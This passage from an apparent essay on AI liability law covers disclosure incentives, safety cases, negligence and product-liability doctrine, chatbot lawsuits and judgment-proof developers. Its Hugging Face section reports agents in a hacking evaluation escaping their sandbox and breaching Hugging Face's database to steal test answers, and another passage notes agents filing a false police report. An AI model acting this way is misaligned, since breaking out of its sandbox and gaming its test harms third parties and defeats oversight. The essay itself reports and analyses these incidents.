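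Berger and another law professor, Aaron Twerski, later suggested that patients who can't prove that a drug injured them should still be able to claim damages for losing the chance to make an informed choice. They drew on the lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that patients blamed for birth defects. Bernstein (2005), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*, criticised the proposal. Researchers had studied Bendectin unusually thoroughly, which makes it an awkward example for reformers and shows that a manufacturer can spend years in court even when it has plenty of research. According to an article that Wagner quotes, judges became increasingly certain that the claims weren't valid.

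### How a duty to publish can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that forcing companies to publish results they would otherwise hide can leave the public knowing less.

Some invented figures illustrate their argument. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The seller will earn $100 million if buyers learn that it is safe and $20 million if they learn that it is dangerous. Where sellers must publish their test results, buyers assume that a seller who publishes none hasn't tested, and that seller earns $50 million. A tested product earns $60 million on average, so the seller will pay at most $10 million for a test.

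Where publication is voluntary, buyers suspect that silence may hide bad news, so a silent seller earns only $40 million. A seller that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, which earns it $70 million on average, so it will now pay up to $30 million for the test. If the test costs $20 million, the seller tests under the voluntary rule and publishes half of the results, but doesn't test under the mandatory rule.

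Polinsky and Shavell find that either requiring disclosure or allowing secrecy can be better, since disclosure lets buyers see the bad results that already exist. The same is true under negligence, because a company that takes due care doesn't compensate its customers, so they still care about the risk. Under strict liability, the choice between the two rules makes no difference in their model. Customers are fully compensated for any harm, so they have no reason to avoid a dangerous product, and the company still wants to know the risk so that it can set its price.

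The model needs some adjustment for AI, because the people harmed may not be the customers. A bank that uses an AI system to write software might not pay less for it after learning that it could help terrorists. The developer would worry more about regulators and lawsuits than about what customers will pay, but a duty to publish would still give it a reason not to test, because it could no longer keep a bad result quiet.

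California's law is open to this criticism because it requires large developers to publish information but lets them decide how thoroughly to assess their models. The European code is less open to it because signatories must evaluate their models as well as report on them. Polinsky and Shavell note that requiring disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could fully control how much information companies gathered. A compulsory safety case is an attempt at such control, because a developer that hasn't done the tests has no evidence for its argument.

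### What the jury saw in the Pinto case

Companies worry about their internal records as well as their published ones. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated in a memo that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than making an $11 repair, and a jury punished the company after reading the memo.

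Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford wrote a memo in 1973 for the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The memo covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all American manufacturers, and had nothing to do with rear-end collisions. In it, Ford compared a cost of $137 million with benefits of $49.5 million, using the regulator's figure of about $200,000 for a life. Ford didn't estimate what it would pay in lawsuits. In the best-known trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the judge didn't let the jury see the memo.

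The jurors saw other documents instead, including results of crash tests in which fuel tanks failed at about 20 miles per hour, and estimates that various improvements would cost a few dollars per car. In 1978 they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981.

The true version is more troubling for safety cases than the popular one. Ford lost on ordinary test results and price estimates, which a careful engineering department keeps. It had found a danger and left it in place, so the verdict is easy to defend. But the Hand formula also justifies leaving a danger in place when removing it would cost more than the expected harm. Suppose our developer has installed its safeguards and is considering another that would cost $30 million and prevent an expected loss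 of $10 million. Under the formula, it can decline. If somebody then dies, the victim's lawyer will read the jury a document in which the company compared the cost of the safeguard with the expected harm and decided not to install it.

Honest safety cases contain many documents that could be used against the company in court. Under the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, for example, a company has to record which precautions it rejected and why. A company worried about being sued might ask its staff to discuss risk estimates by telephone instead of in writing, or to replace a number with a phrase such as "some residual concern".

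A developer might also have its lawyers commission the tests, so that it can claim legal privilege over the results. Privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, but a company can try to claim it more broadly. In 2006 a federal judge found that lawyers for American tobacco companies had vetted scientific research and used baseless claims of privilege to protect themselves.

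AI developers have the same motive. van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability could discourage them from investigating or documenting risks, though they present this as a danger and name no company that has done it. Outsiders would find it hard to detect, because the arrangement is meant to hide the work. Some public evidence points the other way. OpenAI's training guidelines call for written dissents, which would be useful to a victim's lawyer. Nobody outside the company can judge how candid these dissents are without reading them.

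### The case for writing things down

*Catastrophic Liability* defends thorough record-keeping partly by citing a study of the nuclear industry by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut. They consulted judges, lawyers and insurers, and concluded that good documentation of a company's governance can significantly reduce its liability. The paper recommends that AI developers write a safety case for each major release and include in it any unexpected capabilities they discovered during training.

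Part of the argument is that voluntary standards already matter in court. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk suggests that developers have a plan for halting a system whose risk is unacceptable. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that a court could treat a missing plan as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if the company has publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and promised to follow such standards. The paper probably goes too far in suggesting that many companies are already in breach, since it identifies no court that has applied the framework this way. But it is right that as more developers test and keep records, a company that doesn't will look more careless.

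Companies have also lost cases because records were missing. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a 1988 Missouri case, people sued a chemical plant over eight years of toxic releases. They couldn't show which chemicals had reached them or in what amounts, because the company had failed to record its spills and had never installed the monitors it had promised. The court ruled for them anyway, writing that the proof the company demanded "was made impossible by the very conduct of the defendant". Wagner mentions that other lawyers have attacked the decision as irrational, and a company could hardly have predicted it.

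Records of safety testing help a company in a lawsuit if it dealt with the dangers it found, and hurt it if it did nothing. That is a reasonable bargain for most companies. But a developer has to decide whether to look for dangers without knowing what it will find or how much a remedy will cost. Advice to document everything is much less reassuring when the only remedy might be to abandon a model that cost billions to train.

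### Duties, privilege and protected staff

van der Merwe and colleagues suggest three ways in which legislators could respond. They could require developers to investigate and document risks, declare that doing so counts as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks.

A legal duty works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. The developer in the example saves $25 million by not testing, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change its decision, even if it were certain to pay. A European fine of $600 million would change it if the developer thought the chance of having to pay was more than about one in 24.

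Legislators must also decide what the duty covers. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test for fire but not for poisonous smoke. If a rule names a specific test, companies will run that test and perhaps no others. A duty to write a safety case is broader, because a reviewer can ask why the argument doesn't mention heavier riders. But that duty is harder for a court to enforce.

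Counting investigation as evidence of care would reassure a developer that wants to test but fears the results, but it would not persuade a developer to test if it expects to pay nothing by staying ignorant. Strict liability would make that second developer pay despite its ignorance, as long as victims can prove causation and the company has enough money. It would also make candid records less risky for developers, because victims would not have to prove carelessness, although the records could still support punitive damages.

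Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, wants courts to apply liability rules that make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on a "knowledge remedy" proposed by fellow law professor Alexandra Lahav. Such investigations could produce evidence that no individual victim could afford to gather, but for a frontier model, the evidence would probably come after the harm.

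Another possibility is to keep some safety records out of court, as the United States does for roads. Local governments seeking certain federal safety funds have to list their dangerous crossings and junctions, and they objected that the lists would help people sue them. Congress barred the use of this material in lawsuits over accidents at those places, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003. The protection doesn't cover records that the police collected for their own purposes.

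A similar privilege for AI would have to be narrow. If it covered test results, the developer could spend $20 million on testing, discover that its model was dangerous and release it unchanged, with no more risk of losing a negligence case than if it had never tested. It would then have no reason to pay for tests or act on the results. A more sensible rule would protect the dissent and rough estimates that staff write while arguing about a model, but let the court see the test results and the final decision. Even this rule would deprive victims of some of their best evidence, so it makes sense only together with a duty to test.

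Whistleblower protection can bring out suspicions that a company never wrote down. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. In the worked example, ignorance cost the developer nothing only because nobody could prove that it had suspected a 10% chance of danger. An engineer who heard the suspicion discussed could prove it, and the developer would then have been careless not to install safeguards. Managers who expect staff to speak up have less to gain from leaving things unsaid. But legal protection helps only if staff believe they can use it without losing their careers, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have shaken that belief. If a test was never run, a whistleblower can reveal only that someone proposed it and who turned it down.

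## What does existing law let people claim, and what does safety evidence do in court?

People harmed by an AI model in the United States have to rely mostly on law that courts developed for cars, drugs and explosives. Suppose a developer releases a model as an online service, and a criminal with modest skills uses it to break into a hospital's network and wipe the servers. The hospital spends $30 million on repairs, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see her records. The criminal has no money, so the hospital and the patient's family sue the developer.

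### The hospital attack as a negligence claim

The victims must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty and that the breach caused their loss. The duty is the easiest of these to prove. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it can protect a hospital that has never used the model. But it covers only foreseeable harm. A safety case would help the victims here, because a developer that had listed attacks on hospitals as a hazard could hardly argue that one was unforeseeable.

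The family has a simpler claim than the hospital, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The hospital would have to persuade the judge that wiped servers count as damaged property.

A safety case mostly helps the developer on the question of breach, because the developer can use it to show the jury what attacks it tested, how well its filters worked and why it accepted the remaining risk. But it would hurt the developer if staff had switched off a filter that the safety case relied on.

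Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask fairly narrow questions about reasonable care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks they will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a model. If Weil is right, a court hearing a negligence case might never examine the main claim of a safety case, that the model was safe enough to release.

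To prove causation, the victims must show that more care by the developer would probably have prevented the attack. The developer will reply that the criminal could have carried it out with a search engine or a rival's model. An inability argument supports this reply, but a safeguard argument weakens it, because a developer that relies on safeguards has already accepted that the model can give real help.

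Experiments like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could also serve as evidence. If a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by R, and never hinders anyone, then the share of successful attackers who would have failed without it is

1 − 1/R

Hong and colleagues estimated R at about 1.4 for laboratory tasks, which gives a share of 29%. The share exceeds one half only if R is more than 2, and many American courts have looked for a doubling of risk in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals.

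A regulator might instead measure the absolute increase in attackers' success rate. A model that raises this rate from 2% to 5% adds 3 percentage points, so it would pass the 5-point limit in the earlier example. Yet 60% of the people who succeeded with it would have failed without it. A developer could therefore have an approved safety case and still lose on causation. The criminal's chat logs would probably count for more than any statistic, because they show what the model contributed.

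The developer can also argue that it isn't responsible because the criminal chose to attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues say the modern trend is to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard to claim after so many AI companies have warned about it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Whether the hospital wins might therefore depend on the state.

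### Whether a model is a product

Product liability would let victims challenge the model's design instead of the developer's conduct. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product. Courts most often held that it was not, unless it was part of a physical object.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, took a broader view in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to slides on the case from George Mason University, the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such claims against technology companies. Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed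 to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Other judges don't have to follow it. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California trial in which a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court did not extend product liability to the platforms. So victims can evidently win a case about software design without proving that software is a product.

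If the court accepts that the model is a product, the victims must show a defect. California has two tests for defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a 16-year-old's suicide, rely on this test. It suits their case better than the hospital's, because ordinary consumers have no settled idea of how well a model should resist a hacker's requests.

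The second test compares the design's risks with its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California case, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A compulsory safety case would place a similar burden of proof on the developer, but before release instead of after an injury. In many other states, the victim must identify a reasonable alternative design. The developer's safety case might describe one among the safeguards the developer considered and rejected.

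### Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

The family might also ask for strict liability by arguing that developing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a town. Courts consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. The family's argument is stronger because the possible harm is large and only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A convincing safety case would help the developer by showing that care can make the activity acceptably safe. If the developer admitted that it had no reliable way to control its model, that would strengthen the family's argument.

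Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably accept this argument, but courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also rarely apply this kind of strict liability to objects the manufacturer no longer controls. That would probably be a bigger obstacle for downloaded weights than for an online service, which the developer still runs. If the family won on this ground, the developer would have to pay compensation despite its safety case, though the safety case might help against punitive damages.

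### Following the rules

Breaking a safety rule hurts a developer in court more than following it helps. If a company violates a statute designed to prevent the harm that occurred, a court will often treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence, or even as conclusive evidence, which is called negligence per se. A court might not apply this doctrine to California's SB 53, which sets no standard for resisting hackers.

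Courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless legislators have decided otherwise. Lawmakers tend to write minimum rules, and AI models change faster than legislation. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence either, as Judge Learned Hand held in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*, though departing from it is strong evidence of carelessness.

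A published safety policy is also evidence, though a company's promises don't define its legal duty. If the developer promised to test each model against professional hackers and then didn't, the hospital's lawyer will show the jury the promise. The developer may answer that it set itself a higher standard than the law requires, which is fair in some cases but may not persuade a jury.

A regulator's approval of a safety case therefore wouldn't normally end a lawsuit, though Congress could give approval that effect. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks many state-law claims over medical devices that passed the government's strictest pre-sale review. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about granting AI developers similar protection, since lawsuits can catch risks that regulators miss.

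### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state is late, victims there will mostly have to rely on its old rules, because a directive binds governments and doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Models already on sale by then will also stay under the old rules, but this will soon matter less because developers replace their models so often.

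Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property (unless they use it only for work), and loss of data (unless they use it for work at all). In the hospital example, the patient's family could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover the cost of its servers. The criminal's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model had contributed to the death. The family would have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A knife isn't defective just because somebody used it in a stabbing, so the family would need to argue that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse this kind of help.

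Under the directive, once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Lawyers will probably argue about whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements.

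Another presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link because the technology is so complex. They need only show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a safety case would be an obvious way to try. A company that never tested will have little evidence for a rebuttal, although it may also have little to disclose.

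A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, which removes much of the benefit of not testing. A developer can't use this defence if it skipped a known test that would have revealed the danger. It might succeed if no existing test could have revealed the danger, as may be true of some kinds of deception by a model. A developer that still controls a service after release must keep up with new knowledge. Member states can restrict this defence.

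In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence and other fault. It could have helped companies such as the hospital as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, treats both directives as signs that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for victims to prove AI harm, but notes that liability still largely stops at national borders. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and it gives dangerous advice, the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled.

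### The chatbot cases

Most American claims for injuries caused by AI models concern conversations rather than cyberattacks. In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, drawing on the motion to combine the cases. Of those eight, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four include claims of negligence per se.

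Part of causation is easier to prove in these cases because the plaintiffs can use the saved conversations to show exactly what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI can still argue that the person would have died anyway.

Three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to the hospital example, because the user attacked other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI's defence follows the steps described above, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A developer would find it harder to describe a working program for wiping a hospital's servers as factual information. Law360's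 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

Courts have so far decided mostly preliminary questions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, but the issue was only whether a similar state court case should go first (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

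State governments are suing under different laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, a claim that governments have used against opioid companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed coordinated lawsuits on 14 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar case from Texas.

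A candid safety case is especially important in consumer protection claims. The state tries to show that what the company told the public differed from what it knew, and the safety case records what it knew. If this private document matches the company's advertising, it is good evidence for the company.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. This incident raises a different legal problem, because no criminal chose the target. The test was a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, ran without the filters that public versions have. OpenAI (2026) says they got online through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software components. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its production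 database to get them.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a later lawsuit, which gives a longer timeline based largely on reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of Artifactory on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, the agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of its systems to having administrator access across several computer clusters. About 700 agents took part.

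Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

In a negligence case, the jury would want to know what OpenAI understood on 7 July. If staff restarted the test with much the same barriers, knowing that agents had taken over the service, breach would be fairly easy to prove. A safety case for the test would have had to explain why the barriers were now good enough, and either side might have wanted to show it to the jury.

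But Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by the time others did. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

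Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law. LASST relies on a statute, in force since January, that stops developers from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST has to overcome two difficulties. The computer crime law requires knowing access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that people at OpenAI either knew or were wilfully blind. The METR report, as LASST cites it, shows that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but a court would have to decide whether an agent's reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge. The new statute removes an excuse, but it does not establish that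 anyone at OpenAI knew.

The other difficulty is that LASST wasn't hacked. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as enough of an injury to sue, so the argument has some chance. LASST is asking for an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct) but not damages, so a win would not make OpenAI pay for the harm to Hugging Face.

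### Lawsuits to stop development before harm

On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they cite recent incidents and the companies' own warnings. In September Florida had made a narrower request, for a temporary order against new OpenAI models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

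The San Francisco lawsuit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the challenged practices, including the development of superintelligence and self-improving AI systems.

Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also describes AI agents that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got into an Australian government health database.

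These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that a catastrophe would be unforeseeable. They don't show that any particular training run is dangerous, and the non-profits bear the burden of proof. California judges can also decline to use this law to settle complex policy questions that they think belong to legislators or regulators. Many judges would probably see a request for an order against all new models as raising such a question.

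A developer could answer the lawsuit with a safety case for its current training run. OpenAI's guidelines now require a safety case that includes a colleague's written dissent. If OpenAI relied on that safety case in court, the non-profits would ask to see the dissent too.

### What has come out in court

The documents made public so far show little about how companies decide that a model is safe. Courts have been quite quick to order companies to give plaintiffs chat logs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to hand over his logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. These logs show what one user and the model wrote, but not what the company had learned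 from testing the model.

In May, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his diary to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Florida now quotes the diary in its own case, though the passages concern OpenAI's plans to become a profit-making company, not its tests. Florida also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings, according to lawyers writing in National Law Review. The lawyers advise AI companies to keep thorough records of safety reviews, risk assessments and attempts to break the model's protections, as a "first line of defense".

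The most detailed safety evidence in these lawsuits comes from reports that OpenAI and METR chose to publish about the Hugging Face incident. LASST built much of its complaint from those reports within five weeks, and company lawyers might well cite that as a reason not to publish similar reports. Plaintiffs could eventually obtain unpublished test results and records of internal arguments about release through discovery. But courts often let companies keep such documents confidential before trial, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

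## Where does liability fail to deter, and what do studies of its effects show?

If a court orders a developer with only $100 million to pay $2 billion, it can collect at most $100 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains how this affects precautions. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 liability the same as one that brings a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

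### Harm larger than the company

In the invented example, testing first cost the developer $25 million on average. Under strict liability, releasing the model untested carried a 10% chance of paying $2 billion, an expected cost of $200 million. If the developer can pay at most $100 million and nothing else changes, its expected liability without testing falls to $10 million, so it doesn't test. The public still faces an expected loss of $200 million. With these costs, any developer worth less than $250 million would skip the test.

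Judgment-proof companies also engage in too much risky activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only what it has. Similarly, a small AI company might release a model that it would hold back if it had to pay for all the harm.

The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the safeguards in the example worked only half the time. Under strict liability, a developer that tested and installed them would still pay whenever the safeguards failed, so testing would be worthwhile only if the developer had more than $500 million to lose. Under negligence, a developer that takes due care isn't liable, so having $250 million to lose would be enough to make testing worthwhile. This counts against strict liability for poorly funded developers, but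 only if courts know which tests to expect.

Many companies that build products on other people's models are small. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal advice a classic judgment-proof problem, because young companies with little money often provide it. One response is to let victims collect from a richer company that shares the blame. Suppose a jury finds a bankrupt app maker 70% at fault for an injury and the developer of the underlying model 30%. Under several liability, the developer pays only its 30%, but under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from the developer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability when two or more careless parties cause one indivisible harm through generative AI, while acknowledging that it could slow smaller developers.

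### What the largest developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion liability. Trout took that to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could survive it, and many start-ups probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic.

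Both companies have grown a great deal since. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026) and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). But both had operating losses, so either would have to pay $20 billion out of savings or raise it from investors just after a disaster. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could compete with victims for its remaining assets.

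American regulators value a prevented death at about $10 million. The AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* uses this figure to judge roughly what companies could pay.

| Deaths | Harm at $10 million each | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | About three days of Anthropic's revenue |
| 2,000 | $20 billion | Trout's limit of commercial insurance for one company |
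| 100,000 | $1 trillion | Nearly the whole surplus of US property and casualty insurers |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | Beyond any company or insurer |

Courts tend to award somewhat less per death than the value regulators use, partly because tort law doesn't count what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Liability can still deter some events that the law already calls catastrophes, because California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the largest developers could pay for a disaster of that size. It stops working somewhere in the thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, depending on the company. Beyond that point, as the essay in Noema explains, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. For example, it would save no money by adding a safeguard that reduced the toll from a million deaths to 100,000.

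### Harm that nobody pays for

A rich company may also escape payment. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines both problems in one expression:

expected liability = p × q × min(h, y)

where p is the probability of an accident, q the chance that the company is sued for it, h the harm and y the company's assets. If q is one in ten, even a developer that can pay the full $2 billion expects to pay only $20 million, so again it doesn't test.

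Victims may not know who harmed them, as with an untraceable biological attack, or each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. People who get bad legal advice from an AI system have particular trouble suing, because they turned to the system when they lacked legal help, and they need that help to sue.

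In theory, a court can correct for this by dividing the damages by q. If one harm in ten leads to payment, a developer held liable should pay ten times the harm, or $20 billion. This restores its expected liability to $200 million, but only if it has $20 billion to pay. Multiplying damages makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because a developer with less than $2.5 billion still wouldn't test, whereas the threshold was $250 million when every harm led to payment.

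Delay also weakens liability's deterrent effect. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $2 billion payment due in 25 years is worth about $185 million today, and a 10% chance of owing it is worth $18.5 million. Someone could use model weights downloaded this year in an attack many years from now. The EU's new Product Liability Directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

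Models with downloadable weights raise several of these difficulties at once, especially if the developer is abroad. Users leave no logs with the developer, and they can remove its protections. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that even if a victim wins, the judgment may be hard to enforce against a company with few assets in the victim's country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Without them, strong liability rules might lead some developers to move abroad. Even an ordinary cross-border claim is daunting. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead. A rule requiring safety cases would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers that publish their weights.

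Weil adds that governments are often immune from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability would therefore do little to restrain a government that took over the leading AI companies.

### The fear of falling behind

Trout concludes that competition probably does more than limited assets to make frontier developers take too little care. This surprised Trout, who had expected limited assets to be the main reason. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Many AI companies lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so falling behind a rival is a more immediate threat to them than an unlikely disaster.

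In the example, testing first saves the developer $175 million on average under full liability. But if testing delays the release and the developer would lose more than that in sales, it will release the model untested. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, losing 3% of sales for two months would be enough. Most of those customers would use a rival's model instead, so the company's loss is much larger than society's. Competition can therefore distort the decision even when the company expects to pay for every injury.

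Trout's guess about two executives is weak evidence, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra at some cost. Competition also doesn't discourage every precaution. Trout expects companies to work hard to stop models from inventing facts, because customers leave over unreliability, though mostly not over a danger to strangers.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability with rules that companies must meet in advance. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. It may also be cheaper to run, because legal costs arise only after somebody is hurt. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued.

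In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Suppose it requires a $20 million test from every developer. If each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the test is a waste for a model that could do at most $100 million of harm and may be far too little for one that could do $50 billion. Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is generally best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, and liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. But if companies have too little to lose from liability, it won't push them beyond the standard.

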